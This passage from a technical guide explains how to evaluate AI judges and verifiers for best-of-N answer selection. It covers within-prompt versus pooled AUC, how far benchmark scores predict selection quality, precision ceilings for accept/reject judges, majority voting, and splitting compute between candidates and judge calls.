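Papers on judges that label answers right or wrong often report the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true accept rate against the false accept rate as the score required for acceptance varies. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC resembles pairwise accuracy, except that the two answers may belong to different prompts.

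For selection, the useful version compares only answers to the same prompt. If prompt x has $n^+$ correct candidates and $n^-$ wrong ones, its AUC is

$$\text{AUC}_x = \frac{1}{n^+ n^-}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} \Big(\mathbf{1}[S_i > S_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[S_i = S_j]\Big)$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging this over all prompts that have both kinds of candidate gives the within-prompt AUC. It is pairwise accuracy for right-wrong pairs, with half credit for ties and equal weight for each prompt.

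Pooled and within-prompt accuracy can differ widely. Suppose the workload is the one from the previous section, half easy prompts (90% of answers correct) and half hard ones (10%). A judge scores every answer to an easy prompt above every answer to a hard one, and otherwise scores at random. If you draw one correct and one wrong answer from the whole pool, there is an 81% chance that the correct one comes from an easy prompt and the wrong one from a hard prompt, and the judge orders all of these pairs correctly. In another 18% of draws, both answers come from the same kind of prompt, and the judge gets half of those right. The pooled AUC is 0.81 + 0.09, or 0.90. The within-prompt AUC is only 0.5, so the judge's choices are no better than random.

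Pairs of answers to the same prompt have almost no influence on a pooled AUC. If a test has M prompts with equal numbers of candidates, at most 1 in M right-wrong pairs compares two answers to the same prompt. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pooled AUC, defined over randomly chosen correct and wrong solutions. Most of its test sets have 448 maths problems with 64 solutions each. On those sets, when the judge scores one final answer per solution, at least 447 in every 448 comparisons are between solutions to different problems.

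Their verifier may do well at both tasks. It processes all the solutions to a problem together and uses the share that agree on each answer, which can indicate both how hard the problem is and which answer is likely to be right. The pooled AUC can't separate these two skills, so only best-of-N accuracy, which Kim and colleagues also report, shows how well the verifier selects. On AMC12, a set of 134 competition problems, it picked a correct solution from 64 candidates 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best of the other methods.

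Even a within-prompt AUC leaves out the shape of the curve, which matters increasingly as N grows.

### Do benchmark scores predict selection?

A direct way to validate a benchmark is to run many judges on it, use the same judges for best-of-N selection on other tasks, and compare the results. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) did this with candidates from one 13-billion-parameter model. Reward models with higher benchmark scores produced larger gains on MATH and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Other teams tested judges in the settings where they are used. According to Malik and colleagues, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a reward model guides training. The JETTS benchmark (2025) tests language-model judges in methods that use extra computation at answer time.

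In a larger check, Malik and colleagues generated 16 candidates for each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, on seven tasks covering maths, code, factual questions, reasoning, instruction following and chat. They used each of 113 reward models, some already published and others trained by the team, to pick one candidate per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

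That is good evidence that the benchmark separates strong judges from weak ones. It is weaker evidence about the order of the strongest, because a correlation falls when the judges under comparison have similar scores. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, and a shortlist's benchmark scores vary by a fraction k as much as the full set's, the correlation within the shortlist is

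$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

For r = 0.87 and k = 1/3, r′ is 0.51. The lower value is the relevant one for a team choosing among a few leading judges. The averages also hide differences between tasks. Benchmark scores predicted results less well on PopQA, which tests factual recall, and IFEval, which tests instruction following, than on the other tasks. All the candidates came from a single model, so the study doesn't show whether the judges would rank in the same order with another generator.

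The same benchmark was a poor guide to how well reward models work in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. Malik and colleagues ran this training with 17 reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, but some with higher scores gave much worse ones, mainly because the researchers had built them from a different starting model than the one being trained. In a theoretical analysis, Razin and colleagues similarly found that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be less effective for training than a less accurate one. A team should therefore check that a benchmark was validated on selection before using it to choose a judge for best-of-N.

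### Near misses

RewardBench 2 mostly contains short exchanges. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on research agents, which are language models that search for sources over many steps and write a long report. The researchers copied existing agent runs and had a language model insert one flaw into each copy, such as an invented finding or a search that dropped part of the user's request. Two trained annotators checked that the flaw was present in the edited copy, absent from the original, and the only major change. This produced 472 pairs of original and flawed runs, with 140 flaws in the reasoning, 132 in the use of tools, and 200 in the final report.

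Fourteen judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the original and the edited copy separately. The best results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. Ties counted as failures, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing. If all the failures on reports were ties, half credit for ties would raise 47.5% to 74%. If none were, the judge would have preferred the flawed report more often than the sound one. The two cases call for different remedies, so an accuracy figure that counts ties as failures needs a tie rate beside it.

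The researchers then grouped each original with four to seven flawed versions and counted a success only if the original had the highest score. Accuracy fell more when judges compared whole records of an agent's steps than when they compared final reports. Some of the drop was inevitable, because the original now had to beat every flawed version instead of just one, so the difference between the two kinds of material is more informative. Wang and colleagues suggest that final reports are easier to compare because they are more compact, while flaws in an agent's steps are spread over a long record.

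The candidates in these groups are identical apart from small edits, which is unusual for best-of-N selection. One edit changed "admits" to "admit". Another changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different chemical, which made a claim about fertiliser false. Missing either counts as one error, though the first hardly matters to the user. Candidates from separate agent runs would differ in many more ways, some of them easier to spot. The results are a reason for caution about judges that must detect a small flaw in long material, but they don't estimate how often a judge would choose badly among ordinary candidates.

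### When pairwise accuracy gets the order right

Pairwise accuracy can still be a good way to rank judges, even when it greatly overstates how often they choose well. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, compared three ways of training a large reward model on labels from a smaller one. They applied each method to three training sets and tested the nine resulting models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels based on GPT-4's ratings.

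| Training data | Method | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Standard | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | Confidence-based | 70.5% | 47.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | Anchored | 72.1% | 48.9% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Standard | 70.3% | 44.2% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Confidence-based | 70.5% | 44.2% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Anchored | 70.7% | 45.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Standard | 76.4% | 53.6% |
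| UltraFeedback | Confidence-based | 75.5% | 52.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Anchored | 77.4% | 55.5% |

The confidence-based method reinforces the large model's confident predictions when they conflict with the small model's labels. The anchored method, which Le and colleagues propose, keeps the large model's internal representations close to those it had before training. For each set of training data, pairwise and best-of-4 accuracy rank the three methods in the same order. Across all nine models, the two measures agree on which model is better in 33 of the 36 pairs. The other three pairs differ by less than one percentage point in pairwise accuracy.

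Not all of this agreement is strong evidence. With Anthropic Helpful as training data, the standard and confidence-based methods differ by only 0.03 points in best-of-4 accuracy, and their order by pairwise accuracy on UltraFeedback reverses in the paper's main results, which average three training runs. But the two measures agree well on the larger differences, and choosing the model with the highest pairwise accuracy would also have given a team the best selector of the nine. Agreement was more likely here because both measures used the same dataset and the same source of labels.

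### Applying a rank to one system

The agreement is much weaker when the benchmark differs from the deployment. Le and colleagues also trained a reward model on HelpSteer3's original labels, without the smaller model. It correctly ordered 79.3% of test pairs from HelpSteer3, but only 61.0% of those from Anthropic Helpful. Both datasets are meant to capture helpfulness, but their prompts and labelling methods differ, and the preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

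The order of judges can also change from one test set to another. When Le and colleagues trained judges on HelpSteer3 with labels from the smaller model, the standard method reached 75.7% on HelpSteer3's own test pairs. SEAM, a method in which the larger model writes reasons to help the smaller one label the data, reached 58.4%. On Anthropic Helpful, SEAM led by 62.9% to 54.4%. A team judging short conversational answers would have chosen the worse method if it had relied on the HelpSteer3 ranking.

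A judge's score in the relevant area is a better guide than its overall rank. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fifth and a much smaller reward model ranked first, but in maths Gemini scored 89.8% and the smaller model 77.6%. The score of a language-model judge like Gemini also depends on the form of the test. Malik and colleagues tried asking such judges to pick the best of four answers and to rate each answer separately, and reported whichever worked better. The published score may therefore be too high for a system that uses the other form.

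A benchmark rank can justify dropping judges that score far below the rest on similar tasks. It can't show which of two judges with similar scores will choose better from a particular generator's answers, or whether either will choose well enough to make drawing extra candidates worthwhile. Recovery and regret depend on how much that generator's answers differ in quality, which a benchmark built from other models' answers doesn't measure.

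## How to predict success when the judge accepts or rejects

It is easier to work out whether extra candidates are worth drawing when the judge only accepts or rejects. Unit tests work this way, and so does a language model that answers only whether a solution is correct. From three probabilities, you can predict how often the system will return a correct answer and how much drawing more candidates can raise that rate.

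Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct. The *true accept rate*, t, is the probability that the judge accepts a correct candidate, and the *false accept rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The system draws N candidates for one task, picks one at random from those the judge accepts, and fails if the judge accepts none.

A single draw gives a correct candidate that the judge accepts with probability a = tp, and a wrong one that it accepts with probability f(1 − p). The judge therefore accepts a draw with probability s = a + f(1 − p). If the draws are independent, it accepts at least one of N with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. Each accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many others the judge has accepted. Multiplying the two gives

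$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{a}{s}\,\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big)$$

As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Drawing more candidates doesn't change this *precision ceiling*.

Suppose that on a hard task 5% of answers are correct (p = 0.05), and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). Then the share of answers that are both correct and accepted is a = 0.045, and the share accepted overall is s = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14. The ceiling on the success rate is a/s = 0.045/0.14, or 32%.

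| Candidates | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 31% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% |

Going from 20 candidates to 100 makes it almost certain that a correct one exists, but adds about 1.5 points to success.

### Why 90% accuracy can mean 32% precision

This judge gives the right verdict on 90% of correct candidates and 90% of wrong ones, so its accuracy is 90% at any value of p. The ceiling, however, falls as p falls. It is 90% when half the candidates are correct, 32% when one in 20 is, and 8% when one in 100 is. On a hard task, there are so many wrong candidates that the 10% the judge accepts outnumber the correct ones it accepts.

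A judge that rejects everything has higher accuracy, even though it never returns an answer. At p = 0.05, 95% of candidates are wrong, so this judge is right 95% of the time.

The ceiling is easier to reason about as odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

The first ratio comes from the generator and the task, and the second from the judge. Here the odds start at 1 to 19, and acceptance by the judge multiplies them by 9. The resulting odds of 9 to 19 correspond to a probability of 32%.

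A judge can therefore have high precision on a benchmark because most of the benchmark's items are correct. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, tested judges that score each step of a solution instead of the whole. One, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. Its precision was still 89% because about 86% of the benchmark's steps were correct (a figure worked back from these rates). If half the steps had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have given a precision of 58%.

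Two quantities in these examples are easy to confuse, and papers call both the "false positive rate". The false accept rate is the share of *wrong* candidates that the judge accepts, which is 10% for the judge at the start. One minus the precision is the share of *accepted* candidates that are wrong, which is 68% for the same judge on the same task.

### What each kind of error costs

The ceiling depends on the judge only through the ratio f/t, so doubling the false accept rate f lowers it exactly as much as halving the true accept rate t. But f can improve far more than t. If t is already 0.9, a better judge can raise it by a factor of about 1.1 at most, while f might fall tenfold. The next table keeps p at 0.05.

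| True accept rate | False accept rate | Ceiling | Success, 10 candidates | Success, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 32% | 25% | 32% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 34% | 27% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 83% | 35% | 82% |
| 0.45 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 19% | 14% | 19% |

The judge in the fourth row rejects more than half of the correct candidates but never accepts a wrong one. Its success rate is lower than the first judge's at 10 candidates but nearly three times as high at 100. It needs about 101 candidates to reach 90% success, compared with about 50 for a judge with t = 0.9 and no false accepts. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any false accepts keep success below 100% however many candidates there are, while false rejects alone only slow the approach to 100%.

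That second result holds only when f is exactly zero. In the last row, where f is 0.1, the same low true accept rate reduces the ceiling from 32% to 19%. Drawing more samples also doesn't help when false rejects are systematic. Tests that require a particular output format will reject every correct program that uses another, so a generator that always uses another format will fail however many times it tries.

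With one candidate, only false rejects affect the success rate, which is tp with the judge and p without it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using a coding agent and a language-model judge that estimates the probability that a fix is right. One unfiltered attempt fixed 32.5% of bugs. Accepting the attempt only if the judge gave it at least 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, so the judge rejected nearly a quarter of the good fixes, with no second attempt to replace them. The loss may be worth it to a team that would rather return nothing than a wrong fix, but the formula counts both as failures.

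### Averages hide the hard tasks

The values of p, t and f belong to one task, and putting their averages over many tasks into the formula can give a badly wrong prediction. Suppose the judge still has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and average correctness is still 5%, but a tenth of the tasks have p = 0.5 and the rest have p = 0. The ceiling is 90% on the first group and zero on the others, so overall success levels off at 9% instead of the 32% that the formula gives for p = 0.05. A test with one candidate per task wouldn't reveal the difference, because success is 4.5% whether p varies this way or is 0.05 on every task.

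Real tasks are closer to the uneven case. Iyengar used the 10,000 answers that Brown and colleagues released for each of 128 MATH problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, coverage after 10 tries would be 96%. It was actually 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

For the same reason, adding a second model helps less than it seems to. On those problems, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 problems both models failed more than 95% of the time. If their failures were independent, the best mix of the two would have raised coverage by 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6. The second model's value depends on whether it does better on the tasks that the first one still fails after many tries, which its overall accuracy doesn't measure.

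The success formula extends to mixtures. Give every candidate a random arrival time between 0 and 1. Picking at random among accepted candidates is then the same as picking the earliest one. A candidate arriving at time u wins if it is correct, the judge accepts it, and the judge accepts nothing that came before it. Any one candidate from model j both arrives before u and passes the judge with probability $s_j u$. If model j supplies $n_j$ candidates, the chance that no candidate at all does so is $R(u) = \prod_j (1-s_j u)^{n_j}$. The winner itself doesn't have to meet this condition, so its own factor is divided out, and success on one task is

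$$P(\text{success}) = \int_0^1 R(u)\,\sum_j \frac{n_j\,a_j}{1-s_j u}\;du$$

For one model, the integral equals the formula at the start of the section. In both cases, the last step is to average over tasks.

### Can a weaker model catch up by trying more often?

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether a cheap model with unit tests and many attempts could replace an expensive one. It used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, which have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. The original tests served as the judge, and the extended tests provided the reference labels.

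The team used at least 200 attempts per task from each model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+. They dropped tasks with faulty tests, including any where a program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, which left 150 tasks in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+. The judge therefore never rejected a correct program, and with unlimited attempts a model's success rate on a task would equal the share of its passing programs that are correct.

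That share was lower for weaker models. In many cases it was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, so no number of attempts would have let the weaker model match it. The condition is simple to state:

$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{correct}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct}\mid\text{passes the tests})$$

One of the wrong programs that passed the original tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to integers. It passed because the tests contained only integers. Wrong programs that passed these tests were also less likely than correct ones to follow instructions about naming, line length and comments.

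The models are old now, and GPT-4o is no longer a strong coder, but the inequality doesn't depend on which models are used. A more serious limitation is that the result depends on how good the tests are, and tasks with poor tests drove most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than a tenth of passing programs were wrong. Better tests for those tasks would raise the ceiling, which more attempts could not do. The limits for the weakest models also involve some guesswork, because those models never passed the tests on some tasks. Command Light still had many such tasks after 1,000 attempts at each.

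### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

The formula treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, so raising N never lowers the predicted success rate. In practice, a buggy program that passes the tests may be much worse than one that fails them.

Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, returning no program a value of 0, and a wrong program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They shuffled the 200 attempts per HumanEval task 1,000 times and calculated the average value of stopping after K attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best K was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. When the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, the best K was zero.

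Easy tasks yield an accepted program quickly, so the tasks still open after several rejections are mostly hard ones. Accepted programs are more often wrong on hard tasks, so programs accepted on later attempts are more often wrong overall, even though an accepted program for a given task is just as likely to be correct on the hundredth attempt as on the first.

In their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. An attempt has an 87% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. The table below shows the effect calculated from these values. Each row counts only tasks whose earlier attempts all failed the tests.

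| Attempt | Correct and accepted, share of all tasks | Wrong and accepted, share of all tasks | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if an accepted answer would have a probability of being correct above c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the system should stop after two attempts. With c = 2 it is 67%, and one attempt is best. Above about c = 5, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average. A team can apply this rule to its own system by labelling accepted answers as correct or wrong and grouping them by the number of attempts they took.

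How quickly the share of wrong answers rises depends on the generator. It rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best K for the latter was considerably larger when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

### Answers that took many attempts

In *Mining or Synthesis?* (February 2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in maths. They drew up to eight answers per problem from Qwen3-8B and accepted those whose final answer matched the answer key. They then grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get an accepted answer. Three mathematics PhDs checked 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group they came from.

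| Attempts needed | Wrong share of accepted answers, human check | Range from two language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 7–12% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 10–18% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 13–24% |

With 100 answers per group, chance could explain the difference between 28% and 35%, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 28% and 49%. The percentages themselves need more caution than the trend. The judge had the answer key, so most of the "wrong" answers presumably reached the right final number through unsound reasoning. Many of them would count as correct in a system that returns only the number. The first group also left out problems where both of the first two attempts passed, and those problems would probably have had the soundest answers.

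Bayes' rule explains the trend. If a judge never rejects correct answers and its false accept rate is f, then an observed acceptance rate of 1/N gives an estimate for p of about (1/N − f)/(1 − f). With f = 0.1, the estimated chance that the accepted answer is wrong is 11% after one acceptance in two attempts, 33% after one in four, and 78% after one in eight. At one in ten, false accepts alone would explain the acceptance, so the best estimate of p is zero. A single acceptance is weak evidence for any exact figure, but Rao and colleagues prove that the expected chance of error keeps rising with N if all values of p are equally likely at the start.

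They then deliberately replaced the correct answer with 0 in the answer key for 20% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B produced an answer matching the false key in 4.3% of cases with two attempts and in 28.1% with 16. So when teams keep accepted answers as training data, more attempts bring in more of the problems on which the judge is wrong.

### Do stronger models fool judges more or less?

The two meanings of "false positive" make the research on this question look contradictory. Stroebl and colleagues write that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates. Iyengar, using the same released samples, reports that the false positive rate rises with model strength and calls this a replication of their finding.

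Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured how often the tests accepted wrong programs. That rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with model accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval+.

Both can be true because a strong model makes so few errors. Suppose a weak model is correct 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, with those two false accept rates, and the tests never reject a correct program. Of the weak model's accepted programs, 0.0135/0.1135, or 12%, are wrong. For the strong model, the share is 0.031/0.931, or 3%. The strong model's wrong programs pass the tests about 20 times as often, but its accepted programs are still less than a third as likely to be wrong.

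Language-model judges follow the same pattern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and judges on 12 benchmarks of maths, knowledge and reasoning. As generators got stronger, the judges rejected far fewer of the wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of the correct ones. Judges also recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems, but there was no clear trend with difficulty in how well they recognised wrong ones.

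This helps weak generators somewhat. When the same judge filtered answers from Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, the performance gap between them shrank by 75.5%, because the smaller model's errors were easier to catch. This is compatible with the limit that Stroebl and colleagues found, because they compared a weak model with a much stronger one on tasks whose tests let some wrong answers pass.

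If the judge gives a score and the team accepts everything above a cut-off, setting a separate cut-off for each generator can fix part of the problem. Iyengar compared Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version on 500 MATH problems, using 19 reward models as judges. At a fixed cut-off, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often than from the smaller one. The larger model's answers scored higher whether they were right or wrong. When he set a separate cut-off for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. This fix isn't available for unit tests, which have no cut-off. With either kind of judge, t and f need to be measured again when the generator changes.

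### When asking more judges lowers precision

Taking a majority of several verdicts reduces errors if each verdict is an independent chance to catch a wrong answer. But some wrong answers are convincing enough that most judges accept them. In the released data, Llama 3.1 70B produced 11,015 wrong answers on the same 500 MATH problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

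Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the rates at which a majority of k calls accepts correct and wrong candidates. Since the precision ceiling depends only on the ratio of false to true accepts, k calls lower it compared with one call exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

A majority vote over repeated calls lowers the ceiling when it increases false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. Iyengar gives an example with p = 0.4. Sixty percent of wrong answers are convincing, and each call accepts these with probability 0.75 and the other wrong answers with probability 0.05. One call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. With very many calls, the majority accepts all the convincing ones and none of the rest, so the false-accept rate rises to 60%. If every call accepts the same 90% of correct answers, the majority also accepts 90%, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

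However, a rise in false accepts isn't enough by itself to lower the ceiling. Suppose the wrong answers stay as they are, but each call accepts any correct answer with probability 0.6. A majority vote over many calls then accepts all the correct answers. True accepts grow by a factor of 1.67 and false accepts by 1.28, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested majorities of nine calls, each made to one of the eight judges at random. On the MATH problems, the majority vote raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance rose by a larger factor for wrong answers, so the condition holds on the pooled figures. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, but its average barely moved. Despite the eight extra calls per answer, measured success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points.

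On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut false accepts by a quarter and raised true accepts by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. These results come from eight different models, and nine calls to one model could share more errors. A team has to measure whether judges share a blind spot on a given kind of task.

Averaging accept rates across questions also gives misleading predictions. When Iyengar predicted the GPQA gains from each judge's overall accept rates, he got 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, at least twice the real gains. The rates varied with question difficulty, and using each question's own rates brought the predictions to within 0.2 points of the real gains.

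### Splitting a budget between candidates and judge calls

Every extra judge call leaves less money for candidates. If a candidate costs c, a judge call costs v, and the system makes k calls per candidate, a budget of B buys B/(c + kv) candidates, rounded down. The success formula shows which split between candidates and judge calls is better. In the next table, the judge is the one from the start of the section (p = 0.05, t = 0.9, f = 0.1), and a call costs the same as a candidate.

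| Budget | One call each | Three calls, independent errors | Three calls, identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6% (4 candidates) | 9.4% (2 candidates) | 8.4% (2 candidates) |
| 40 | 30.6% (20 candidates) | 35.1% (10 candidates) | 25.0% (10 candidates) |

When the budget is small, the main risk is that no candidate is correct, so it should go toward generating more candidates. When the budget is larger, success is already near its ceiling, and extra judge calls are worthwhile if they raise that ceiling. If the calls always agree, they are a waste at any budget.

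Iyengar built a planner, SPLIT, that makes this choice from a pilot. The team draws a batch of candidates for each of a set of tasks (32 in most of his tests), runs the judge on them and labels them. The planner estimates how difficulty and judge errors vary between tasks and how much models and judges fail together. It then uses the success formula to predict the success of every plan on a list, and chooses the plan with the highest prediction. The plans can differ in their generators, number of judge calls and cut-off for acceptance. He fitted the planner on half the tasks in each benchmark and tested it on the other half, measuring how many percentage points its chosen plan fell short of the best plan in hindsight.

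| Choosing the number of judge calls | Shortfall, MATH problems | Shortfall, GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT, using each task's own judge rates | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent judge calls | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Always one call | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Across all the benchmarks, some version of the planner came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best plan, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on at least one of them. On the 128 MATH problems, which used a simulated judge, "always use the strongest model" lost about 12 points because a small budget didn't allow even one answer from the 70B model. The planner used three answers from the 8B model. On programming-contest problems with real tests, the planner led the strongest-model rule by 0.3 points, which could be chance, and under some ways of pricing the models the rule did better by about half a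 point.

The choice of version also matters. On SWE-bench Verified, the version that allowed the judge's accuracy to vary between bugs fell 0.33 points short. The version with one pair of accept rates for all bugs fell 2.36 points short, hardly better than a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which fell 2.62 short. When the software chose between the two versions, the shortfall was 0.56 points. The best plan there used no judge for one attempt, a lenient cut-off for two and a stricter one from four. However, with two or more attempts, taking the one with the highest score beat every cut-off. That rule has a different upper limit, set by the judge's precision at the top of the score range.

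SPLIT ranks plans better than it forecasts success. On the MATH problems, its worst forecast at each budget was off by 11 points on average, so its predicted success rate is too inaccurate to promise to users. Its choices still lost only 0.54 points, because most of the error was the same for every plan and cancelled out when the plans were compared. A simple curve fitted to the pilot data predicted coverage slightly better than SPLIT did, and predicted the results of picking the highest-scoring answer about twice as accurately.

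A simpler way to save compute, which needs no planner, is to stop at the first candidate the judge accepts. For a single task, this gives the same success rate as drawing all N candidates and picking at random from those the judge accepts. In simulations based on measured rates for the programming-contest problems, stopping early cut compute by 5 to 25% with almost no change in the success rate. Using the saved compute on tasks that still had no accepted candidate raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

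All these calculations assume that candidates for a task are independent once its difficulty is known. Near-copies of one wrong answer break that assumption, and Iyengar warns that they may bias the planner most when N is large. The pilot also needs to use the generators the team will deploy. When Iyengar forecast the coverage of 175 coding systems from a small pilot of the oldest ones, every method's predictions were far too low.

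## How to predict the gain when the judge's errors are random noise

Often the judge gives scores instead of verdicts, and the candidates vary in quality instead of being right or wrong. You can then predict the gain from selection from three numbers: the correlation between score and quality among candidates for the same prompt, how much those candidates vary in quality, and how many there are. The prediction assumes that each score is the candidate's true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise are both normally distributed.

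### The expected gain

Let $\sigma_O$ be the standard deviation of quality among candidates for one prompt, or the *spread* for short. The judge's score for candidate i is

$$S_i = O_i + e_i$$

where the noise $e_i$ averages zero, has standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and is independent of quality and of the noise in other scores. A real judge may use another scale, but stretching or shifting all its scores doesn't change which candidate wins. The within-prompt correlation is

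$$r = \frac{\sigma_O}{\sqrt{\sigma_O^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

Let $m_N$ be the average value of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for N = 2, 1.03 for N = 4, 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. The winning score is therefore, on average, $m_N$ standard deviations above the mean score.

Only part of that lead is quality. Under the normal model, a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average has a quality that is, on average, only rz standard deviations above average. The judge chooses by score alone, so this also applies to the winner, and

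$$E[O_{\text{judge}}] - E[O_{\text{random}}] = r\,\sigma_O\,m_N$$

A perfect judge has r = 1, so its gain is $\sigma_O m_N$. Dividing an imperfect judge's gain by this leaves r, so recovery equals the within-prompt correlation at every N.

Hubert Brogden, a US Army personnel researcher, published an early form of this result in 1946 for selecting people by test score, and restated it in *A new coefficient* (1949). His measure, selective efficiency, is the same ratio as recovery. It equals the correlation between test score and performance at every pass mark if average performance rises in a straight line with test score and the distributions of scores and performance have the same shape. The normal model meets both conditions, as do some others. When either condition fails, Brogden advised calculating the efficiency directly at the pass mark in use.

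The next table gives the gain over a random pick, measured in spreads.

| r | Pairwise accuracy | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 59% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.76 |
| 0.90 | 86% | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.38 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

A judge with r = 0.70 gains more from 4 candidates (0.72 spreads) than a judge with r = 0.27 gains from 100 (0.68). The weaker judge would need about 160 candidates to match that gain. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the gain by 63%, and so does keeping 10 candidates and raising r from 0.27 to 0.44.

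The pairwise accuracies come from the formula

$$P(\text{right order}) = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The difference between two candidates' scores and the difference between their qualities are also normal, with the same correlation r, and the formula gives the probability that these two differences have the same sign. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, wrote the same probability as an integral and solved it numerically.

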